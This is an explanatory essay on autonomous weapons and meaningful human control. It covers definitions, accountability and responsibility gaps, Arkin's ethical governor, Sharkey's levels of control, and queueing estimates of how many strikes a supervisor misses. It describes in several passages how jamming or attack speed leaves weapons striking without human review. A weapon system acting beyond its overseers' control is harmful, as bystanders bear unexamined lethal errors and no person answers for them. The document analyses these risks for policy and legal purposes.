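# Human control and accountability for autonomous weapons that make unforeseeable decisions

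## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do control and accountability mean here?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. After a person deploys it, its sensors and software determine what it hits. Some of these weapons are decades old, and navies have mostly used them against incoming missiles. The dispute about them began around 2008, when engineers, philosophers and lawyers proposed that robotic weapons stay under human control so that a person could always be held accountable for what the weapons did. Since 2014, governments have discussed the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties to the treaty decide by consensus.

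A weapon that picks its own targets may pick one that neither its designers nor the people who launched it could reasonably have foreseen. The hard part of the dispute is deciding whether anyone controlled such an attack and who should answer for it.

### Selecting and engaging

The definition depends on two functions: selecting, which means picking out a particular target, and engaging, which means using force against it. The US Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes a nearly identical definition from the US Department of Defense. It points out that this definition is based on what the human operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

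A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work gives the example of CAPTOR, a naval mine that the United States fielded in 1979. Anchored in deep water, CAPTOR listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy excludes mines, but CAPTOR functioned as an autonomous weapon.

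A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot, who may be thousands of kilometres away, looks at the video, chooses the target and fires. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either. The Pentagon's Project Maven picks out objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) explains that at least one human decision stands between the output of such software and any use of force. He adds that this decision can shrink to a mere confirmation, which is a real worry, but a different one from the worry about weapons that need no confirmation.

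A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the aircraft. This is true even though the missile steers itself after launch and the pilot may be unable to call it back.

Weapons aimed at a group of targets are harder to classify. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, glides over a concentration of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own vehicle. Work explains that the Pentagon does not count it as autonomous, because a person chose the group. The CCW's group of government experts came to a similar view in September 2026, when it adopted a working definition by consensus. According to an automatic UN transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a "specific group of targets" means something like a particular formation that the attackers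 have themselves identified. If they name only a class of objects and the system determines which members of the class to attack, he said, the weapon falls under the definition. He added that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose.

Writers also sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. A weapon with a human on the loop (a human-supervised weapon) counts as autonomous because it selects and engages targets itself. The labels describe a weapon's mode of operation more than its hardware. A crew can change the mode with a switch, and an enemy can put the supervisor out of the loop by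 jamming the radio link.

### What armed forces use in 2026

The most familiar autonomous weapons defend ships and bases. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, entered US Navy service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. The US Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes for raids too large for their crews to handle, and both can quickly revert to human control.

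Other weapons search for their targets. Operators can launch Israel's Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles until it detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael, has a mode that uses images. Its software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then checks images from the bomb's seeker for a match. Sari describes both weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and thinks the SPICE-250 delegates more to the machine because it has to use visual features as a proxy for the facts that make something a lawful target.

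The drones in Ukraine that finish an attack on their own are harder to classify. According to public descriptions, a pilot usually marks a target on the video feed and software steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Because a person has selected the target, the drone falls outside the definition. Software that could find and lock on to a target without the pilot would bring it inside, and someone watching from the ground could not tell the difference. In March, bdnews24 (2026) reported the use of AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, but that description doesn't establish what the human did in any given strike. The Turkish outlet Anews said in November 2026 that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in an individual attack. Published descriptions of the design provide most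 of the information needed to classify Phalanx or Harpy, but the evidence about a single drone strike is usually held by the unit that carried it out.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) that armed forces mostly kept these weapons in fixed positions, in simple and unpopulated surroundings, and aimed them at objects rather than directly at people. Its more recent position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), still describes use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but warns that armed forces are loosening these limits. A good safety record away from civilians is little evidence that the weapons would be safe in a town.

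### Control, responsibility and accountability

The main term in the debate is "meaningful human control", which means enough human involvement for people to direct the use of force and answer for it. People disagree about what involvement is enough. Some of it can come before launch, through operational constraints, which limit a weapon's target types, area, duration and number of attacks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group, includes all four limits as ways to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects.

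Debates about autonomous weapons often conflate responsibility, accountability and legal liability. Responsibility is the moral relation that makes it fair to blame or credit someone for an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and face consequences for it before some authority. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or an order to pay under a specific legal rule.

Suppose a technician carelessly loads an old signature library into a radar-hunting munition, and the munition destroys the radar of a civilian airport. The technician is responsible because his carelessness caused the harm. The commander who ordered the launch may have done nothing wrong, but she is accountable, which means she has to explain the strike to an inquiry and accept the consequences. The manufacturer, whose equipment accepted the old file without a warning, may be liable for damages under a law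 on defective products, even if nobody blames its engineers.

The chain of accountability is the line of people, from designer to commander to operator, who can be held responsible for an attack. The law does not treat them all the same way. The ICRC's 2014 report lists several separate legal regimes, including state responsibility, international criminal law, product liability and corporate criminal liability, and each requires different proof.

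In the airport example, a careless technician could be blamed. But the munition might have hit the airport even if the library had been current, the testing thorough and the orders sound. If it would be unfair to blame anyone for that, the case is a responsibility gap. The CCW draft states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", which rules out blaming the munition but does not identify a person to blame instead.

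### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their attacks only at the military side.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
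- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians. In particular, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

Proportionality permits some civilian harm, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm against the expected military advantage. These are unlike things, and the result depends on what the target is, where it is and who is nearby. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks, which makes it less mechanical than it may look. The attacker must gather information about the target, judge how reliable that information is, classify the target in law, and confirm that what they are about to strike is the target they classified. Sari calls the last task individuation.

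These duties fall on people and states. A munition, like a rifle, cannot break the law. The question is whether people can meet their duties when a machine performs some of the tasks.

### The case of the twenty munitions

An invented case will help keep the arguments concrete. A commander releases twenty loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Their targets are air-defence vehicles, meaning trucks and tracked vehicles that carry radars or anti-aircraft missiles. The munitions may strike only inside a 10 km by 10 km box and only for two hours, and each can strike once. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The case can vary in whether a supervisor has a link good enough to call a munition off. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon or operation.

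The commander knows in advance that there will be at most twenty strikes, all within 100 square kilometres and before the two hours are up. She also knows that if the recognition software works, they will all hit one kind of vehicle. She does not know how many such vehicles are in the area, which of them the munitions will find, or what will be next to those vehicles when the munitions strike.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a weapon close to this, a small munition called LOCAAS for hunting mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it could fly out 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy any target that matched its library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially over larger search areas or longer missions. A data link would have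 let a human decide whether the munition should continue, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

This case is fairly easy for the weapon's defenders because air-defence vehicles are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that this lowers the risk, since a tank or a military radar is unlikely to have become a civilian object by the time the weapon strikes. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may well carry only civilians in the afternoon.

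Even so, whether an attack is lawful depends heavily on the particular vehicle. Sari observes that the status of mobile rocket launchers as lawful targets doesn't establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If it is a launcher, proportionality also depends on whether it stands in an empty field or beside a clinic.

Before launch in our case, people classified air-defence vehicles as lawful targets, built the profile that the software matches against and set how close a match has to be. In the air, each munition gathers the data, tests it against the profile and selects a particular vehicle.

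Lawyers disagree about whether that division of labour is acceptable. Sari reports that the ICRC thinks the legal judgements belong to humans and so must come before activation. On this view, when the commander releases the munitions, she must be satisfied that every strike they might make in the box during the two hours would be lawful. Sari replies that at that moment there is no particular vehicle to judge yet. If humans had to complete every legal judgement by then, he argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, and the ICRC itself does not go that far. He would let the machine do part of the verification if the operator can anticipate how it will do so and can account afterwards for how it did.

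Suppose the ninth munition destroys a launcher beside a clinic and kills four patients. Both positions have to deal with the fact that the commander chose the box and the type of target, but no person chose that launcher.

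## What did the proposals of around 2008 ask for, and why?

Writers on robotic weapons around 2008 mostly agreed that a human had to answer for what a robot did, but they disagreed about when that person had to exercise control. Some wanted a human to decide on every shot, while others thought that good rules, testing and signed approval before launch would be enough.

At the time, the US armed forces had thousands of robots, and very few of them carried weapons. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) cites press reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralized 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. One armed model, SWORDS, was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun. It could drive to a location by satellite navigation, but a soldier at a safe distance fired the gun.

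At the start of the 2000s, the US Congress set a target for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In December 2007 the Pentagon published a roadmap for unmanned systems that ran to 2032. Lin and colleagues noted that the word "ethics" did not appear in it and that its only acknowledgement of risk was a sentence about privacy.

Accidents had already happened. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of its own soldiers and wounding fourteen. The next spring, news stories claimed that SWORDS robots in Iraq had swung their guns toward friendly troops without a command. Later stories contradicted this but reported that the robots had malfunctioned during development.

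Human control also had military disadvantages. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 law-review article by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, gives two reasons why armed forces were moving toward autonomy. A robot that depends on a radio link is useless when the link fails, and humans make decisions slowly compared with the speed of the machines around them.

### A study for the US Navy

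The Navy's research office paid for the most detailed early treatment, in which two philosophers and an engineer at California Polytechnic State University examined the risks. Lin and colleagues defined autonomy as a machine's capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, once someone has activated it and at least in some areas of its operation. This is much broader than the definition governments now use. A Predator drone had some autonomy in this sense because it made some navigational decisions, though none about strikes.

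They thought the ethical problems came from a system's ability to make choices that nobody had predicted. They therefore set aside a rival measure, which scores autonomy by how long a machine runs before it has to check back with a person. A landmine never checks back, so that measure would give it infinite autonomy even though it makes no choices.

The proposals of around 2008 gave two reasons to expect autonomous weapons to make unforeseeable decisions. First, teams write military programs with millions of lines of code, and no team member knows the whole program, so parts of it can interact in ways that nobody has tested. Second, engineers make a robot learn from experience because they can't list every situation in advance. Lin and colleagues point out that if engineers could predict what the robot would learn, they would simply program it that way.

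Their chapter on law starts with product liability as a way to decide who is responsible when a robot kills someone it shouldn't have. A manufacturer is negligent if it knew of a danger and gave no warning, or failed to take proper care against a risk it should have foreseen. Courts can divide responsibility in shares, such as 10 per cent to one party and 90 per cent to another, which suits a machine whose failure may come from both a bad camera and a bad recognition algorithm. But the test depends on foreseeability, and the chapter admits that it is hard to say what is foreseeable in a machine that may develop new ways of acting.

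Lin and colleagues also suggested that the law might come to treat advanced robots as "quasi-agents", which, like children, have only some of the rights and duties of a person. The more practical model for robots is the law of agency, under which an athlete is bound by a contract that her agent signs. Whoever permits a robot to act on their behalf would likewise be legally responsible for its actions. They thought a statute might usefully make this explicit, provided that it did not shield manufacturers from responsibility for poor designs. They saw little point in prosecuting the robot, because punishment is supposed to exact retribution, reform the offender or deter others, and it is hard to see how punishing a machine could do any of these. Destroying a dangerous robot would be a precaution, like destroying a dangerous animal.

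Agency law is mainly about contracts, though, and a wrongful killing in war raises questions of crime, so here the paper relied on a moral argument. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had claimed that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous robot's war crimes. The paper replied that a military robot has no ends of its own. It may choose the means, and even learn better ones, but its final goals and the laws of war must stay in a part of the program that learning cannot alter, an arrangement the paper called a "slave morality". It concluded that the robot is a tool and that a commander is responsible for her choice of tools, unless the robot had a fault that she did not know about and that came from deliberate misprogramming or bad manufacture. In that case, the programmer or manufacturer is responsible.

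Fixed goals, however, do not prevent mistakes of recognition. If one of the commander's twenty munitions dives on an ice-cream van because its software has mistaken the van for a missile launcher, its goal hasn't changed. The error might not count as misprogramming or faulty manufacture either, in which case the commander is blamed for something she could not have predicted. The study is less confident elsewhere, acknowledging that holding the commanding officer responsible may oversimplify matters, for example where inadequate testing let a design problem through and a procurement officer ought to answer for it.

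The proposals of around 2008 relied mainly on testing to deal with unexpected behaviour. They described a "first-generation problem", in which nobody knows what kinds of mistakes a new robot will make until it makes them, and an armed robot's first mistakes may kill people. A kill switch helps only after something has started to go wrong. The proposals therefore called for tests in artificial surroundings without people, followed by a series of harder tests, with civilians nearby only at the very end. Forces could deploy the robot once the tests indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

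They conceded that such tests could not produce certainty, since a test range differs from a battlefield and no one can test a complex program in every possible use. The tests can help estimate how often a robot will err under similar conditions, but they are much less useful for predicting which particular vehicle it will misidentify.

Lin and colleagues did not ask for a person to approve each attack. They noted that the laws of war and rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot) generally require human "eyes on target". But they suggested that well-tested recognition software might arguably replace the human observer, and they expected that keeping a human in the loop would soon make robots much less effective.

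They therefore recommended that developers aim for robots that behave at least as ethically as soldiers, and program them to follow the law of war as a substitute for full morality. Governments should not rush deployment, should disclose enough for outsiders to assess the risks, and should clarify the chain of responsibility. Until robots could tell targets apart reliably, armed forces might confine them to marked "kill boxes", give them non-lethal weapons, leave out any self-defence function so that the robots could hold fire even when at risk, or let them attack only machines and weapons. They also considered a moratorium on research, but thought that most of the problems were not imminent enough to justify one.

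### Canning's rule: machines attack weapons

The idea of attacking only weapons came from John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, who proposed that machines target weapons, including enemy robots, while humans decide whether to target people. A robot that comes to disable an enemy soldier's rifle is targeting the rifle, even though the soldier runs a higher risk of injury if he refuses to drop it.

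Under this rule, accountability for a wrongful killing depends on the target. If a person chose to attack another person, the attacker is accountable. If a machine attacked a weapon and somebody died, whoever sent the machine would presumably defend the death as incidental harm. That defence is plausible for an unattended radar but much weaker for a rifle in a man's hands, because anyone who sends the machine can foresee that the attack will probably kill him.

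The rule doesn't require anyone to predict which weapons a machine will find, but it assumes that the machine can recognise a weapon and hit it without hitting much else. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that machines could do either. Lin and colleagues reported his objection that a robot on an urban patrol might mistake a child's ice-cream cone for a gun. They agreed that, if he was right, Canning had only postponed the problem of telling targets apart, but they still valued the rule as an extra layer of protection.

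The twenty munitions already comply with Canning's rule, since the air-defence vehicles they target are weapons. The four patients in the clinic still die, because the rule restricts what a machine may aim at but doesn't protect people near a permitted target.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build the law into the robot itself. FoAM's *robot ethics*, an online collection of notes, includes the abstract of his 2007 technical report, which lists four elements. The first suppresses unethical actions just before they happen. The second builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviour from the start. The third uses something like emotion to make the robot adapt after it has done wrong, and the fourth advises human operators of their responsibility for deploying it.

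Arkin called the first element an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts data from sensors, mission orders and military networks into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification carries a certainty score, which must pass a threshold that people set before the mission.
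3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks the rules of engagement for an obligation to attack. At least one must apply. An attack that is merely lawful does not go ahead.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The permitted harm rises with the military importance of the target. If every option exceeds the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

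Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 news story about the US military declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery inside its kill zone and proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, but the people in the taxi might well have died. The researchers made up the weapon data and the limits on civilian harm for the demonstration.

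This design makes strong assumptions about predictability, which are justified in one respect. People write the rules in symbols, so an engineer can read them, test them and work out what the governor will do with a given set of statements. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, go further and exclude opaque machine learning from all the ethical components. One component can change the constraints after a mission, but nothing may change during a mission, and the operator must be told about every change before the next mission.

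The governor relies on an input that identifies the people in the cemetery as enemy fighters. Arkin called accurate identification a major assumption of the research and believed engineers would eventually satisfy it. The simulations are therefore evidence that software can apply written rules to a correct description of a scene, but not that a drone can produce such a description. In our case, a governor could have prevented the ninth munition's strike if the clinic was in its data and four deaths exceeded the limit. If the clinic had opened the week before and nobody had updated the map, the same rules might have allowed the strike.

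### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues proposed a second piece of software, which operators would use before a mission. They wanted it to make clear who is responsible if the robot does something unethical, whether because a human overrode it or because its rules were flawed or badly applied.

Their prototype takes the operator through five steps. She first enters her name, military ID number and date of last training, which the system verifies. She then picks a mission from a library that a superior has already approved. Third, the system shows her the obligations under which the robot will use force, one at a time and in plain language, and she must accept each one. After each, she sees related cases from the news and the laws that applied. The fourth step covers any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for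 the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the operator, the commander who authorizes the system, those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. They observe that badly worded or badly explained rules of engagement for human soldiers have often led to needless deaths of soldiers or violations of the law of war.

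The proposals would let a single operator instantly stop the robot from firing, as with an emergency stop. To make it fire when the governor has blocked it, two authorized people must each send a separate message after reading which rules they are about to break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. From the moment of the override, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it bear full responsibility. The proposals also suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

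In the paper's only test of the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, one based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who were told to kill a wounded man. The researchers were still studying whether such screens changed operators' decisions. A tired officer might well click through a list of legal obligations, as people do with warnings every day.

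The responsibility advisor helps with accountability because it keeps the officer's typed name on file, so investigators know whom to call. Responsibility is harder to establish, because even an attentive officer learns only what the robot is supposed to do. Arkin and colleagues believed that an explicit acceptance of responsibility could meet the worries of Sparrow and of Andreas Matthias, who had argued that operators of learning machines can no longer predict what the machines will do. But our commander could read every rule, sign in good faith and still have no way to foresee the strike beside the clinic.

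In a later paper for the UN's disarmament office, Arkin argued that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level", because someone gives the robot its mission, as with a soldier. "In the loop" usually has a much stricter meaning.

### Could a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

Arkin's case for the architecture was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", as he told the *New York Times* in November 2008. He argued this at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He was comparing robots with real soldiers, whose record was poor, and did not expect the machines to be perfect. Lin and colleagues quote a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical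 behaviour.

Marchant and colleagues, a group that included Arkin, gave several reasons why a robot might do better than a human soldier. It feels no fear or anger and needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it may report crimes that the soldiers serving with it would cover up. It might also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988.

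Sharkey thought the comparison premature because the machines could not tell civilians from fighters, which is the first thing the law requires. Insurgents dress as civilians. A fighter who is wounded or has surrendered is no longer a lawful target, though he may look much the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved makeshift white flags at an American Pioneer reconnaissance drone, which was there to assess the damage from a battleship's guns. An autonomous weapon in its place would have needed software that recognised an improvised flag as a sign of surrender.

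Sharkey wanted a human to make each decision to kill and to be accountable for it. He later refined this position into five levels of human control. His rule requires the least foresight of any proposal from this period, because a person judges each target as it comes up and nobody has to predict at launch what the machine will select. The rule assumes that this person has the time and information to judge.

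Arkin's side replied to the concern about discrimination that the governor allows an attack only above a set level of certainty, and that a robot with no life to lose can move closer and look again. Lin and colleagues added that discrimination is hard for soldiers too. They imagined a girl chasing her ball toward a robot in a building known to hold terrorists, and suggested that a frightened soldier might be more likely than the robot to shoot her.

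Caution of this kind works when the software is unsure, but not when it is wrong and the score is high. If the recognition system scores the ice-cream cone as a rifle at 99 per cent, the threshold gives no protection. This safeguard therefore depends heavily on whether the scores can be trusted in places unlike those where engineers tested them, and in 2008 neither man had the data to settle that.

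Sharkey also had a political worry, that defence ministries would use the ethicists and roboticists they paid to justify going ahead without fixing anything. Lin and colleagues, whose own study the Navy funded, answered that outsiders would easily notice if a ministry ignored its advisers, but granted that by then it might be too late for the people harmed.

Several of the advantages Arkin claims have little to do with autonomy. A remotely operated robot has no life to lose either, and its operator can also wait without being in danger. Arkin and colleagues note that their advisor might work with remotely operated robots, and that the governor could warn an operator in direct control that he was about to break a rule. Armed forces could have had those safeguards and still met Sharkey's demand, but they would have given up speed and the ability to fight on when the link is down. Sharkey relied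 heavily on what machines could not yet do, and that objection weakens as they improve. If tests one day showed that robots made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers, he would need another reason to insist on a human decision, such as the difficulty of finding someone to blame.

### Regulation by treaty and by code

Other writers wanted governments to act. Armin Krishnan, a scholar of security policy, argued in 2009 that robots could largely replace soldiers in battle within one or two decades, and that technical, economic and operational pressures would make them steadily more autonomous. He preferred to ban particular types of offensive automatic weapon and write special provisions for defensive ones, because he thought an outright ban would probably fail and might not even be desirable.

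Krishnan's approach puts the first duty on states. A government that fielded a prohibited weapon would have broken the agreement even if no one could say who was to blame for a particular death. The approach also relies less on predicting individual attacks, because the states that negotiate the ban can rule out the types of weapon whose behaviour worries them most. For permitted weapons, however, someone would still have to decide who is responsible when a defensive gun fires at an airliner.

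By 2010 a United Nations human-rights investigator had called for urgent attention to lethal robots, and in September of that year most participants at an expert workshop in Berlin called for international discussion of the dangers. Marchant and colleagues wrote in response to these calls. The group of eleven, which included Lin, Arkin, lawyers and military ethicists, reviewed the tools that governments had and declined to defend a single policy. These tools were ethical principles put into effect through national policy, changes to the law of war or to rules of engagement, treaties, and "soft law" such as codes of conduct, which is not legally binding but can be agreed much faster than a treaty.

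These tools would produce different kinds of accountability. A rule of engagement binds the soldiers under it, and their commanders can discipline them for a breach. A treaty binds the states that join. Someone who breaks a code of conduct may lose little beyond reputation. Marchant and colleagues took no position on who should answer for a robot's war crime. They set out Sparrow's doubts about holding the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible, and called for further investigation. Most firmly, they asked governments to hold the discussion before anyone deployed the weapons.

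## What separates supervised from autonomous action, and does supervision work?

Sharkey wanted a person to decide on every attack. That description fits both an officer who studies a building for a week before ordering a strike and one who taps "yes" when a box appears on a screen. Sharkey proposed five levels of human control to tell such cases apart, and presented them at the ICRC's expert meeting in 2014. The levels range from a human who picks the target and starts the attack to a program that does both without human supervision.

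The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive now in force, uses three categories instead. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

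The two schemes line up roughly like this:

| Sharkey's level | If the human does nothing | Closest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous, if the weapon has any autonomous functions |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| 3. A program selects a target and a human must approve | No attack | Semi-autonomous, if approving counts as selecting |
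| 4. A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Attack | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 5. A program selects and attacks without human involvement | Attack | Autonomous, without supervision |

Sharkey accepted levels 1 and 2 if people have proper conditions for making the decision. He thought level 3 could be acceptable if the human has enough time to deliberate, but that levels 4 and 5 carried an unacceptable risk of mishap. He allowed a possible exception for defensive systems such as Phalanx, which repeat a few fixed actions against incoming shells and missiles while people watch constantly and can shut the systems down quickly.

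The schemes differ most on level 3. In Sharkey's wording, the program selects the target and the human only approves it. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator who approves a target can count as the one who selects it. So a gunner who spends an hour finding a tank and an operator who accepts a computer's suggestion after two seconds may both be using semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also permits supervised weapons that Sharkey would mostly forbid.

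In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini make levels 1 and 2 the default and treat weaker control as an exception that states would have to agree on. They suggest approval might be enough for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, or where a human has confirmed that no civilians are present. A veto might be enough for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. They want stricter control over weapons that loiter, learn or swarm, because these are harder to predict. Their default would therefore require our commander to choose each target for her twenty munitions herself.

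### How one weapon changes category

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers on autonomous weapons, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that autonomy is a spectrum. A weapon's place on it depends on both the technology and how people use it, so the same munition can move along the spectrum within an afternoon.

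The simplest way to change a weapon's level is to change its settings. An air-defence crew can move a weapon from level 3 to level 4 by switching from a mode in which a person fires to one in which the computer fires unless a person objects. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2026) says that the human role in current drones often reflects a hardware limit, but is sometimes only a software choice. Its example is Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, which can complete an attack alone once a human has selected the target.

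If an enemy jams the link to a level 3 weapon, it holds fire because it can't receive approval. A level 4 weapon needs no approval, so losing the link only prevents a human from vetoing its actions, and it carries on at level 5 unless its designers programmed it to stop when it loses contact. A force that expects jamming therefore has a military reason to prefer a level 4 weapon that carries on, even though it is more dangerous to bystanders.

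When a supervised weapon launches attacks faster than its supervisor can look at them, some go ahead unsupervised, even though the weapon itself hasn't changed. The Pentagon still classifies the weapon as supervised because its categories depend on how a weapon is designed.

### Approving and vetoing

Whether a weapon requires approval or only allows a veto, a person sees the proposed target and can prevent the attack. If that person does not respond because they are busy, asleep, confused or out of contact, a weapon that requires approval holds fire, but one that needs no approval will attack.

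A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the proposed attacks are mistakes, that the supervisor fails to reach a fraction *m* of all proposals in time, and that she catches a fraction *d* of the mistakes she does look at. For simplicity, suppose also that mistakes are no more likely to come when she is busy. The share of proposals that end in a mistaken attack is then:

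- with approval, *p* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *d*)
- with a veto, *p* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *d*)]

The veto and approval designs differ in their rate of mistaken attacks by *p* × *m*, the share of proposals that are mistaken and never reviewed. If the supervisor reviews every proposal, the two designs are equally safe. If she reviews none, every mistaken proposal leads to an attack under the veto design, but none does under the approval design.

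Requiring a supervisor's approval also prevents every sound attack that the supervisor doesn't get to. The force may be able to try again if the target is a truck, but it may not get a second chance if the target is a missile heading for a barracks. That is why navies accepted automatic defences decades ago.

The US armed forces expect humans to increasingly monitor AI systems' actions rather than approve them first. Their new targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

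### The time budget for twenty munitions

Suppose the commander assigns a supervisor to her twenty munitions, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge each proposed attack. The munitions were released together, so they may all reach the same column of vehicles at about the same time. The supervisor would have no trouble if the attacks were instead spread evenly over the two hours, because they would come six minutes apart.

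If proposals arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute, the chance that at least one more arrives during a review of *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For a ten-second review (*t* = 1/6), that is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%, at one proposal a minute, and 1 − e^(−5/6), or about 57%, at five a minute. Over the whole raid, another proposal would arrive during roughly three reviews at the slower rate and eleven at the faster one.

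The effect of an interruption depends on whether the new proposal can wait. If proposals can't wait, any that arrive while the supervisor is busy will lapse. A standard result from queueing theory gives the long-run share she misses as λ*t* / (1 + λ*t*), which is one in seven at the slower rate and five in eleven, or about 45%, at the faster one.

Suppose, in addition to these figures, that 5% of proposals are mistakes and that the supervisor catches four out of five of the mistakes she examines. At five attacks a minute, a system that needs her approval would let through about 0.1 mistaken strikes per raid of twenty, and one that acts unless she vetoes would let through about 0.6. The error rates are invented, but the difference comes almost entirely from the proposals that nobody examined.

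A supervisor's performance declines long before she runs out of time to act. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel control 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them toward urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants performed worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. The researchers suggested that people start to do markedly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

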